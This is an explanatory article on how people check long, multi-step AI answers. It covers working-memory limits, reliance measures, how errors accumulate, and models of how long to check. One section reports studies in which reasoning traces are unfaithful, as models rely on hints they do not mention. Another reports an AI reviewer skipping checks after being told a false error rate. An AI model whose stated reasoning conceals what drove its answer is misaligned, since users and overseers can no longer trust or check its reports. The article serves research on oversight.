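# Cognitive load and the checking of long AI answers

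## What checking a long AI answer involves

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training. Many of these models now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the answer itself is often a series of linked steps. The companies that make the models do not guarantee that every step is right, so readers have to find any errors themselves. Researchers in psychology and computer science study how well people do this and what would help them do it better.

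Suppose a household asks an assistant whether solar panels would pay for themselves within ten years. The assistant replies in ten steps:

1. The roof has room for ten panels.
2. Each panel has a rating of 400 watts, so the system comes to 4 kilowatts.
3. A kilowatt of panels in this region yields about 900 kilowatt-hours a year, which makes 3,600 in total.
4. The household pays 40 cents for each kilowatt-hour from the grid.
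5. It will use half of the panels' output itself, or 1,800 kilowatt-hours.
6. That saves $720 a year.
7. The other half goes to the grid at 10 cents, which earns $180.
8. The yearly benefit is $900.
9. Installation costs $8,100.
10. The panels pay for themselves in nine years, so the answer is yes.

The household actually pays 25 cents. At that price the saving in step six falls to $450, the yearly benefit falls to $630, and the panels take almost thirteen years to pay for themselves, so the right answer is no. Yet every calculation after step four is correct (1,800 times 0.40 is 720, and 8,100 divided by 900 is nine).

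To check this answer, a reader has to follow each step, which means knowing what a kilowatt-hour is and seeing which numbers are multiplied together. The reader also has to test steps against outside facts, using a source on local sunshine for step three, an electricity bill for step four, and an installer's quotation for step nine. Checking that each step follows from earlier ones is a separate task. It requires no outside information, but the reader must find the earlier values again or keep them in working memory (the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking). The solar answer passes this last check completely, so someone who redoes all the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

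The reader also has to check for what the answer leaves out. The ten steps don't account for repairs or for panels producing less power as they age. These omissions don't make any line false, so the reader has to think of them without help from the text.

The wrong price affects steps six, eight and ten but not five, seven or nine. A reader who finds the nine-year figure suspiciously short and wants to know why has to work back through the steps it depends on, which are not always consecutive.

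### Answers, traces, summaries and explanations

The household's ten steps were part of the final answer, which is the response the model addresses to the user. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer. Researchers often call it a chain of thought. A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model writes after giving its answer, such as a defence of the figure when the household asks "why nine years?"

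A reasoning trace, a summary of that trace and a post-hoc explanation can look much alike on the screen, though they may come from different models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used all three in an experiment on how people judge AI answers, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek R1, a model whose trace is open to view, solved exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry and produced the traces. GPT-4o-mini condensed those traces into summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations of R1's answers.

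The large companies now mostly offer a summary of the model's reasoning. In the Claude app, users can open it by clicking the "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends the summary as "valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Developers who build on Claude cannot get the raw trace either. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it.

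OpenAI similarly hides the raw reasoning trace from developers and provides a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5. The trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). It is less clear what ChatGPT users see. OpenAI's current help article, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists the levels of thinking a user can choose but does not describe the reasoning text that appears. Google also gives developers summaries, if they switch them on, in place of what its *Gemini thinking* calls the model's "raw thoughts". A newer Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, warns that a summary may be empty or absent. A person using another company's product built on these models may therefore see no reasoning at all.

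When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in 2025, it showed Claude's raw reasoning trace, partly because it said that watching Claude think made its answers easier to check. It switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, saying that this was to prevent misuse. OpenAI hid the raw trace of its first reasoning model, o1, from users in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes the company's reasons, which include user experience and "competitive advantage". He takes the second to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the traces. Raw traces remain available from some downloadable models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models on the company's own servers will not offer them "for the time being".

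### Checking the argument and checking the computation

Even a full trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) repeats. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the question passes through the trace to the answer, and unfaithful when some of it goes straight to the answer, leaving no sign in the trace.

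A common way to look for the shortcut is to slip a hint into the question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. That figure comes from models more than a year old and from questions designed to get them to use the hint. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), in its review of the field, cites 2025 findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform the task. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on models that keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

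Suppose the household's question had mentioned that an installer promised a nine-year payback. The model could have settled on nine years because of that remark and then written steps that lead to that figure. Looking up the electricity price would still reveal the error in step four, whatever led the model to make it. But no amount of checking the steps would reveal the installer's influence, because checking them tests only the written argument and not the computation that produced it.

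A reader who can verify every step may not need anything more, since true premises and sound links support the conclusion whatever their source. The gap matters more to a reader who cannot verify the steps and treats the trace as proof of careful work. A summary widens the gap because it may leave out the wrong price altogether. A flaw in the trace also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the correctness of traces was only loosely related to the correctness of answers.

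### Reliance and how to measure it

This subject grew out of research on automation in aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In the 1990s, psychologists used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They distinguished errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where an operator follows the machine's wrong advice.

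Research on AI answers distinguishes blind acceptance, which means taking an answer as right without examining the steps that support it, from overreliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong. The two often occur together, but a household that accepts a correct answer without reading it has only accepted blindly. If it works through all ten steps, misses the 40 cents and buys the panels, it has overrelied despite checking. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

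Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so a study needs at least two numbers to measure it. Schemmer and colleagues, whose work Palod and colleagues build on, proposed scoring reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately, because older measures show how far people follow advice but not whether they can tell good advice from bad. For example, in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also review, the interventions reduced overreliance on a language model's advice but did not improve appropriate reliance.

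In a hypothetical study, a reader judges 100 long AI answers. Eighty are right and have sound steps. Each of the other twenty is wrong because of a single error that the researchers planted at a known step. The reader either accepts each answer or reports an error and names the step.

| | Reader accepts | Reader reports an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, sound steps | 72 | 8 | 80 |
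| Wrong answers, one planted error | 12 | 8 (correct step in 5) | 20 |
| All answers | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The reader accepts 72 of the 80 right answers, or 90%. Wrong-answer acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the reader judges correct, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Error detection means noticing that a piece of reasoning contains an error, and the reader does this in 8 of the 20 faulty cases, or 40%. Error localisation means naming the faulty step, which the reader does in 5 of the 20, or 25%. In the other three detected cases, the reader correctly suspected an error but for the wrong reason. Dividing by the eight detections instead of the 20 faulty cases would give 63%, so a localisation figure should state its denominator. A false alarm is a report of an error in reasoning that has none, and the reader raises 8 among the 80 sound answers, or 10%.

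A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would detect about half of the errors, more than this reader did, but would also raise a false alarm on about half of the sound answers. The table is also simpler than most experiments. Real readers sometimes doubt an answer without being able to point to an error, or notice a slip and accept the conclusion anyway, so some studies ask about the answer and the steps separately.

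Overall accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct, is the most familiar measure but the least useful one here. The reader in the table judged 80 of the 100 answers correctly (72 plus 8), an accuracy of 80%. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without opening them would also score 80%, while catching none of the errors.

The tie comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The checker's accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*, and the accuracy of someone who accepts everything is *p*. Checking raises accuracy only when (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*, meaning the errors caught outnumber the false alarms. The reader in the table detects 40% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of sound answers, so the break-even point is 80% right answers. With the same detection and false-alarm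 rates, if the model improves to 95% right answers, the checker scores 87.5% and someone who accepts everything scores 95%. If half of the answers are wrong, the checker scores 65% and someone who accepts everything scores 50%.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to rejecting a sound answer and accepting a faulty one, though the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If the household rejects a sound answer, it has to look at its electricity bill again, but if it accepts the faulty one, it spends $8,100 on panels that take years longer than promised to pay off.

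Palod and colleagues had each participant judge four right answers and four wrong ones, because people who trust everything would look like good judges if the AI were nearly perfect. Their main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Wrong-answer acceptance, by contrast, is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. False trust, like accuracy, depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. In the invented table it is 12 out of 84, or 14%, but it would be 40% for the same reader if half the answers were wrong.

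One group of 25 participants in the experiment saw only the question and the AI's answer, without any reasoning. The researchers gave these high school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam so that few could solve them unaided. The group accepted about 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group that small. Their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3%, compared with the 50% that would result from accepting every answer.

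## How working memory limits the checking of linked steps

To check the saving in step six of the solar answer, a reader needs the price from step four and the consumption from step five. Working memory can hold only a few such values, and psychologists have debated the exact number since the 1950s. Their experiments mostly used word lists, graphs and puzzles, so applying the results to AI answers requires some inference.

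### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. The psychologist John Sweller developed a theory of it in the 1980s to explain why students can solve many textbook problems and learn little from them. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), he argued that experts outperform novices mainly because they have schemas, organised knowledge that lets them recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it. A novice has to compare the current state with the goal and search for a move that reduces the difference. This search uses so much working memory that little remains for building schemas. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) describes a limited working memory and a practically unlimited long-term memory that stores schemas.

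By 2011, most descriptions of cognitive load theory divided the load into three parts (Kalyuga, 2011). Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, and extraneous load from how it is presented. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, which matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. In the solar answer, the link between price, consumption and saving is part of the intrinsic load. Having to hunt for the price two screens further up would be extraneous load. Intrinsic and extraneous load add together, so poor presentation does the most harm when the material is already demanding.

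Researchers explain intrinsic load by element interactivity, the number of items a person must hold in mind together to understand one point. Sweller (2010), in *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, extended the idea to extraneous load. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, illustrate element interactivity with the equation 3*x* = 9. A beginner has to take in the equation, the division of both sides by three, and the result *x* = 3, which together contain 15 symbols that make sense only in relation to each other. Someone who knows algebra recalls the procedure from long-term memory and has far fewer elements to handle. Chen, Paas and Sweller call learning the symbols of the chemical elements difficult but not complex, because there are many symbols but a student can learn each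 one separately.

Element interactivity depends on what the reader knows, so nobody can calculate it from an AI answer alone. Researchers can count the elements in a text, but they have to estimate the reader's knowledge from tests or a teacher's judgement. An electrician might read the first three steps of the solar answer as a single fact about a 4-kilowatt system, while the household has to work through each number.

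Sweller and his colleagues were studying learning, not checking. They found that novices learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems, because an example leaves fewer possible moves to consider. An AI answer that shows all its steps looks much like a worked example, so following it should be easier than solving the problem. But someone checking the answer can't assume it is right, as a student can with a textbook example.

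### How much a person can hold and relate

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate, and *The Magical Mystery Four* describes a central store of three to five meaningful items in young adults. An item can be a chunk, which is a group of things remembered as one unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for a person who recognises each group.

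Cowan's estimate applies best when people cannot rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which he and Chen suppressed participants' silent repetition of the words they were memorizing. Participants recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. The numbers change with rehearsal and other materials. In the studies that *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reviews, people could recall around eight digits and nearly six words, but only one or two shaded cubes. *A balancing act of the brain*, a brain-imaging study whose participants managed about seven items, proposes a usual limit of four or five and a reserve limit of up to seven.

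Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to bindings, the temporary links that record which item goes where. In two experiments, people memorised word lists of different lengths and then had to identify a particular word. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that had not been on it. If this carries over to reading, someone partway through a long answer may remember both 25 cents and 10 cents but not which was the buying price and which the selling price.

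A reader who checks a calculation has to both remember numbers and work with them. When people add 79 and 86 in their heads, for example, they store a partial result while they work on the remaining digits. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, distinguished this storage from processing. They measured processing load by the number of interacting variables a person must consider at once in the hardest step of a task. For instance, someone's choice of restaurant may depend on how much money they have, and how much the money matters may depend on the importance of the occasion and how hungry they are. The four variables are the restaurant, money, occasion and hunger. Halford and colleagues put the human limit at about four, with some variation between people.

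Part of their evidence was a survey of 30 academics and graduate students with experience of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Ten said the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence was two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. Halford then tested the limit directly with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Thirty academics completed written descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

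The two studies count variables slightly differently. In 1998 Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction had four, but in the 2005 paper a four-way interaction has four. The limit could therefore be four or five variables, and people who are not academics may do worse.

A task with many steps need not come near this limit. Counting peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy and leaves only a running total to remember. Nesting can make even a short text hard, as in the sentence that Halford and colleagues use as an example, "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has nine words, all of them simple. But a reader cannot settle who saw, met or slept until the whole sentence is in view. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

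### Six separate claims and six linked steps

Suppose the household asks the assistant to describe an installer's offer. The assistant replies with six claims:

1. The panels have a 25-year warranty.
2. The work takes two days.
3. The price includes scaffolding.
4. The firm wants a deposit of 10%.
5. The firm will register the system with the grid company.
6. The firm offers a yearly inspection.

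The reader can compare each claim with the installer's quotation and then forget it, so they hold only one claim in mind at a time. A mistake in one claim does not affect the others. Sixty such claims would take ten times as long to check, but each check would be no harder.

The household then asks whether to add a battery, and this time the steps depend on each other:

1. A small battery would store 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year that the household now sells to the grid. (If the household buys an electric car and charges it at midday, the battery would store only 800.)
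2. Electricity from the grid costs 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the household sells its surplus for 10 cents.
3. Each stored kilowatt-hour therefore saves 15 cents.
4. The battery costs $1,500 and lasts ten years.
5. It therefore costs $150 a year.
6. The battery pays for itself unless the household buys the car.

Step six depends on steps one, three and five and on the case in brackets. The battery costs $150 a year and saves $180 a year without the car, but only $120 with it. The table shows how many numbers and conditions a reader must remember to check the steps in order without looking back.

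| Step | Items the check uses | Items waiting for a later step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without the car | 1,200 kWh | none | 1 |
| 1, with the car | car, 800 kWh | 1,200 kWh | 3 |
| 2 | 25 cents, 10 cents | 1,200 kWh, car, 800 kWh | 5 |
| 3 | 25 cents, 10 cents, 15 cents | 1,200 kWh, car, 800 kWh | 6 |
| 4 | $1,500, ten years | 1,200 kWh, car, 800 kWh, 15 cents | 6 |
| 5 | $1,500, ten years, $150 | 1,200 kWh, car, 800 kWh, 15 cents | 7 |
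| 6 | 1,200 kWh, car, 800 kWh, 15 cents, $150 | none | 5 |

The total number of items is highest at step five, which only divides 1,500 by ten. Most of those items are not needed until step six. Researchers disagree about whether holding them in mind makes the division harder. Halford and colleagues point to evidence that storing information does not necessarily interfere with processing it, so on their account the hardest step would be six, where the most items interact. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* argues that load comes not only from relations between variables but also from knowledge a person must keep in mind for later use.

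One way readers can reduce the load is what Halford and colleagues call segmentation, which means breaking a task into smaller parts and doing them one after another. Someone checking step six could work out the case without the car (1,200 times 0.15 is 180, which is more than 150) and then do the same with 800. Both calculations are easy, but the reader first has to notice that step six contains two cases and that the second comes from a remark in step one, and planning the segments also takes working memory.

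The reader can also chunk steps, for example by remembering "15 cents saved" after checking steps two and three and forgetting the two prices. Halford and colleagues warn that the relations inside a chunk are inaccessible until the person unpacks it. If the grid price rises to 30 cents, each stored kilowatt-hour saves 20 cents, and the battery pays for itself even with the car, since 800 times 0.20 is 160. A reader who remembers only the 15 cents can't see this without going back to step two.

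A person who cannot do either may do a simpler version of the task instead. The reader of the battery answer might correctly confirm that $180 is more than $150, but forget about the car and accept the conclusion. Halford expected that when a problem has too many variables, workers in jobs such as coordinating firefighters may also leave out part of it and then make the wrong decision.

The table's condition that the reader doesn't look back is rather artificial, because the battery answer is short enough to reread. Chen, Paas and Sweller note that people can reduce their load by writing some of the elements down, and in an AI answer the elements are already written down. A reader can therefore search for a value instead of remembering it. Searching takes little effort in six lines but much more in a long reasoning trace, where the value might appear several times in different versions.

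### What readers of long traces report

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users online before building ReasonDiag, a tool that displays reasoning traces as diagrams. Each participant tried to understand a trace that contained errors, find the wrong steps and explain what caused them. Three complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions where the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to change an earlier step. One of these four also found that some steps jumped abruptly from what came before.

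A self-correction strains working memory because the reader has to replace the old value with the new one and remember which later steps used the old one. If Oberauer is right about bindings, readers are also likely to mix up the two versions of the quantity.

The participants also started in different places. One looked first at whether the model's plan was reasonable, another at the key assumptions and results, and a third at passages where the model repeated itself. The survey recorded their opinions and did not measure how many errors they found. Eight of the nine were researchers, engineers or data scientists, so their complaints probably don't come from a lack of practice with such text.

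One possible remedy is to write each step so that the reader never has to look back. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model restate in each step the facts it relied on. Readers could also click on a step to see which others it used. In an online experiment, 80 people each judged four AI solutions to mathematical word problems, two right and two wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. The 37 who saw the self-contained steps found the system more useful and easier to use than the 43 who saw ordinary ones. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

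With the facts restated, the model's output was about three times as long, although part of the increase was formatting code. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit, but the experiment did not measure cognitive load and so cannot confirm this. Word problems may also be too short to strain anyone's memory. Judging by the battery example, how deeply the steps are nested could matter more than how many there are, but neither Schröppel nor Chen, Sritharan and colleagues varied the nesting.

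### How errors add up over many steps

Even a reader who handles every single step well can miss something in a long answer. Let *e* be the probability that a step is wrong and *d* the probability that the reader catches a wrong step. (In the earlier table of 100 answers, *d* referred to whole answers.) A step then contains an uncaught error with probability *e*(1 − *d*) and is free of one with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). If the steps are independent, the chance that *n* steps contain at least one uncaught error is

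1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Suppose that 2% of steps are wrong and the reader catches 80% of them. The chance of an uncaught error is about 2% for an answer with five steps and 18% for one with 50. If the reader catches only 40%, perhaps because the steps refer back to each other and there is too much to hold in working memory, the chance for 50 steps rises to about 45%. To keep the risk at 2% over 50 steps, the reader would have to catch 98% of wrong steps.

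Some of these readers will have caught a different error in the same answer, which gives them a reason to distrust it. The chance that an answer with 50 steps contains at least one error and the reader catches none is (1 − *ed*)⁵⁰ − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰. This is about 8% for the reader who catches 80% of wrong steps and 31% for the one who catches 40%.

Reasoning traces can have more than fifty steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues split 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning traces, into sentences. Each trace had between 28 and 154 sentences that made a checkable claim, with an average of 90. With 90 steps and the same 2% error rate, the more successful reader would have about a 30% chance of missing at least one error, and the other reader would have about a 66% chance.

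False alarms accumulate in the same way. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps has about a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 50 correct steps. In 50-step answers, the reader who catches 80% of errors would find an average of 0.8 real errors and raise almost one false alarm per answer. More than half of this reader's objections would therefore be mistaken, and each would take time to resolve.

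All these figures assume that the steps are independent, but linked steps usually are not. In the solar answer, one wrong price made three later steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers have no errors for the same average error rate. Suppose half of all answers have no wrong steps, and 4% of the steps are wrong in the other half. For the reader who catches 40% of wrong steps, the overall chance of missing at least one error in 50 steps falls from 45% to 35%, but in the faulty half it is 70%.

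The chance of catching an error also varies from step to step. A household that does not understand how it gets paid for surplus electricity will probably miss every mistake about those payments. Later steps may be harder to check because they use more earlier results. If *d* falls as the answer gets longer, the risk grows faster than the formula predicts.

False alarms can cluster too. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built an automatic checker that checks a trace sentence by sentence. About 44% of its false alarms arose because it misjudged a few important early steps and then flagged many later steps that depended on them. A person who wrongly rejects the price in step two of the battery answer would have the same reason to reject steps three and six.

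The formula also counts wrong steps rather than wrong answers. In one trace that a participant examined with ReasonDiag, the model repeatedly got impossible digits in a subtraction and went back several times to fix them. If a reader missed one of the corrected mistakes, the formula would count it as an uncaught error, even though it would no longer affect the result.

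## How people decide how much to check

The calculation of how missed errors add up over many steps used a fixed detection rate for the reader, but readers partly choose that rate. The household could spend half an hour comparing the solar answer with its electricity bill and an installer's quotation, or it could read "nine years" and stop. Stopping early can be reasonable, because checking takes time and most answers from a good assistant are right. A simple model shows how long a reader should check if only the time spent and the harm from a mistake matter.

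### A model of checking time

Let *q* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from an error the reader misses, and *c* the loss from each minute spent checking. Suppose that *t* minutes of checking catch an error, if there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−*kt*). A larger *k* means the answer is easier to search. When *k* is 0.1, a reader takes ten minutes on average to find an error. The first ten minutes of checking then catch 63% of errors, and the next ten catch only another 23%.

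An error survives *t* minutes of checking with probability exp(−*kt*), so the expected cost of the time and the missed errors together is

*ct* + *qL* exp(−*kt*)

Another minute adds *c* to this sum and takes about *qkL* exp(−*kt*) off it. The reader should continue until the two amounts are equal, which happens at

*t* = ln(*qkL*/*c*)/*k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *qkL* is no greater than *c*, even the first minute costs at least as much as it saves, and the best time is zero.

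Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong, an uncaught error costs $100, the reader values a minute at $1, and *k* is 0.1. Then *qkL*/*c* is 2 and the best checking time is 6.9 minutes. Checking for that long catches half of the errors and leaves a 10% risk of an uncaught error. The expected cost is about $17, of which $7 is time, compared with $20 for not checking. A reader who checked for 20 minutes would reduce the risk to under 3%, but the expected cost would be almost $23.

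If the answer is twice as hard to search, perhaps because its steps refer back to each other, *k* is 0.05. The best time then falls to zero and the risk rises to 20%. The table shows the effects of other changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Best checking time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 minutes | 10% |
| Twice as hard to search (*k* = 0.05) | 0 | 20% |
| Twice as easy to search (*k* = 0.2) | 6.9 minutes | 5% |
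| A minute costs twice as much (*c* = $2) | 0 | 20% |
| An error costs ten times as much (*L* = $1,000) | 30 minutes | 1% |
| Twice as likely to be wrong (*q* = 0.4) | 13.9 minutes | 10% |
| Half as likely to be wrong (*q* = 0.1) | 0 | 10% |

In this case, a reader does not check the harder answer at all, because each minute of checking achieves too little. Accepting it blindly is the best decision available to the reader.

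The last two rows leave the same 10% risk as the original example. Whenever any checking is worthwhile, the remaining risk is *c*/(*kL*), which does not depend on *q*. With a more accurate assistant, this reader therefore spends less time checking but misses just as many errors, until fewer than 10% of answers are wrong and the reader stops checking.

The model also assumes that the reader bears the whole cost of an error. If a client or colleague bears half of the $100, the best checking time for the reader alone drops to zero, although the best time for everyone combined is still 6.9 minutes. The model leaves out false alarms too, and including them would make checking less worthwhile.

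### When the reader misjudges the assistant

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses nearly the same model to examine when AI saves time overall. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo makes five assumptions. First, a draft contains at most one error that matters. Second, the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve above, which comes from a 1946 report for the US Navy on search. Third, a draft is sound once the worker has corrected it. Fourth, the worker chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected minutes, including those other people later lose to a missed error, based on a belief about how often drafts are wrong. Fifth, the worker commits to that time in advance and keeps checking even after finding an error. The model also counts the time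 needed to repair an error. If repair takes no time, the model gives the formula above.

In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but ten hours to fix if the worker misses it. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

The exponential detection curve is the least secure assumption. When Lijo tried two other curves, the logarithmic formula no longer held and the remaining risk was no longer constant. He also found that, for any detection curve, a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability never checks longer than a well-informed worker and never lets fewer errors through.

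In the $100 example, 20% of answers are wrong. A reader who believes that only 10% are wrong checks nothing and loses about $3 on average compared with a well-informed reader. A reader who instead believes that 40% are wrong checks for 13.9 minutes and loses about $2. The difference between these losses grows with the size of the mistake. Lijo calculates that overestimating the AI's reliability by a factor of ten can cost nearly five times as much as underestimating it by the same factor.

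Finding out the true error rate also takes checking. The reader in the example would need 29 answers in a row to pass a complete check to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of answers are wrong. At Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, it would take 352. Few people keep such a count, and good results on one kind of question are weak evidence about another.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from another company. The reviewer could look up the companies' accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted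 as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate in 120 reviews. In 96% of these, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. When 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but the reviewer hardly ever made the partial check that the formula gives. Partial checks would have been useful, since even one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, but Lijo estimates that the reviewer lost only a few minutes per brief by not using them.

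Lijo then planted errors in 30% of briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. When he gave the true rate for the same briefs, the reviewer caught every error. Skipping the check was a reasonable response to the false rate, because a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of 18 minutes, and a full check took 27. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

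These results are weak evidence about people. The reviewer's instructions gave an error rate and a price list, but a person has to guess both. Each lookup also put the true figure next to the one in the brief, and reviewers corrected every error that a lookup exposed. A person following an argument can read the faulty step and still miss the error. People get tired and skim, too. The test doesn't show whether they would, like the reviewer, check everything or nothing, or how far they would act on a stated error rate. Lijo collected no data on people, and his prediction that easier checking reduces both errors and total time remains untested even on AI reviewers.

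### The maze experiments

The best evidence that people weigh effort in this way comes from experiments with mazes. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people followed wrong AI advice just as often when it came with an explanation. Some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that checking the explanations had been too much work. They applied to AI advice the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh mental effort against its benefits. Lijo builds on their work.

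In five online experiments, 731 people in total worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line through the maze, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

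The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Without the line, people overrelied more in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). The line made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50). In terms of the model, the line adds little to *k* in a small maze because the maze is already easy to search, but in a large maze, tracing the line takes far less time than finding a route.

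The second experiment replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which described the same kind of path but required participants to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line, in both medium and large mazes. A further analysis found no difference between having the directions and having no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything a person needs to check an answer and still not help, which matters for AI answers because most of their explanations are text.

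In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers instead made errors obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

The fourth experiment varied the reward and kept the display the same. Its 114 participants did some large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and they overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a larger reward for solving mazes without the AI's path and a smaller one for solving them with it. They gave up more of the reward for the highlighted line than for written directions, and more for help with medium mazes than with small ones.

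The researchers recorded which suggestions people accepted, not how long they checked them, so we can only infer that people decided how much effort to spend. The highlighted line might have worked because a line through a wall catches the eye. That can't explain the effect of the bonus, since people saw the same kind of display whether the bonus was one cent or 50 cents. The bonus experiment is therefore the strongest support for the idea that people choose how hard to check.

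The explanations in the maze task were also unusually good, because every wrong path visibly broke a rule. Nothing in the solar answer shows that 40 cents is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their task had low stakes, that some participants enjoyed it, and that people may behave differently in medicine or law.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld judge success by whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, which is known as complementary performance.

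Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments, including the maze study. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing just the AI's recommendation and its confidence had the same result, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results had been published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

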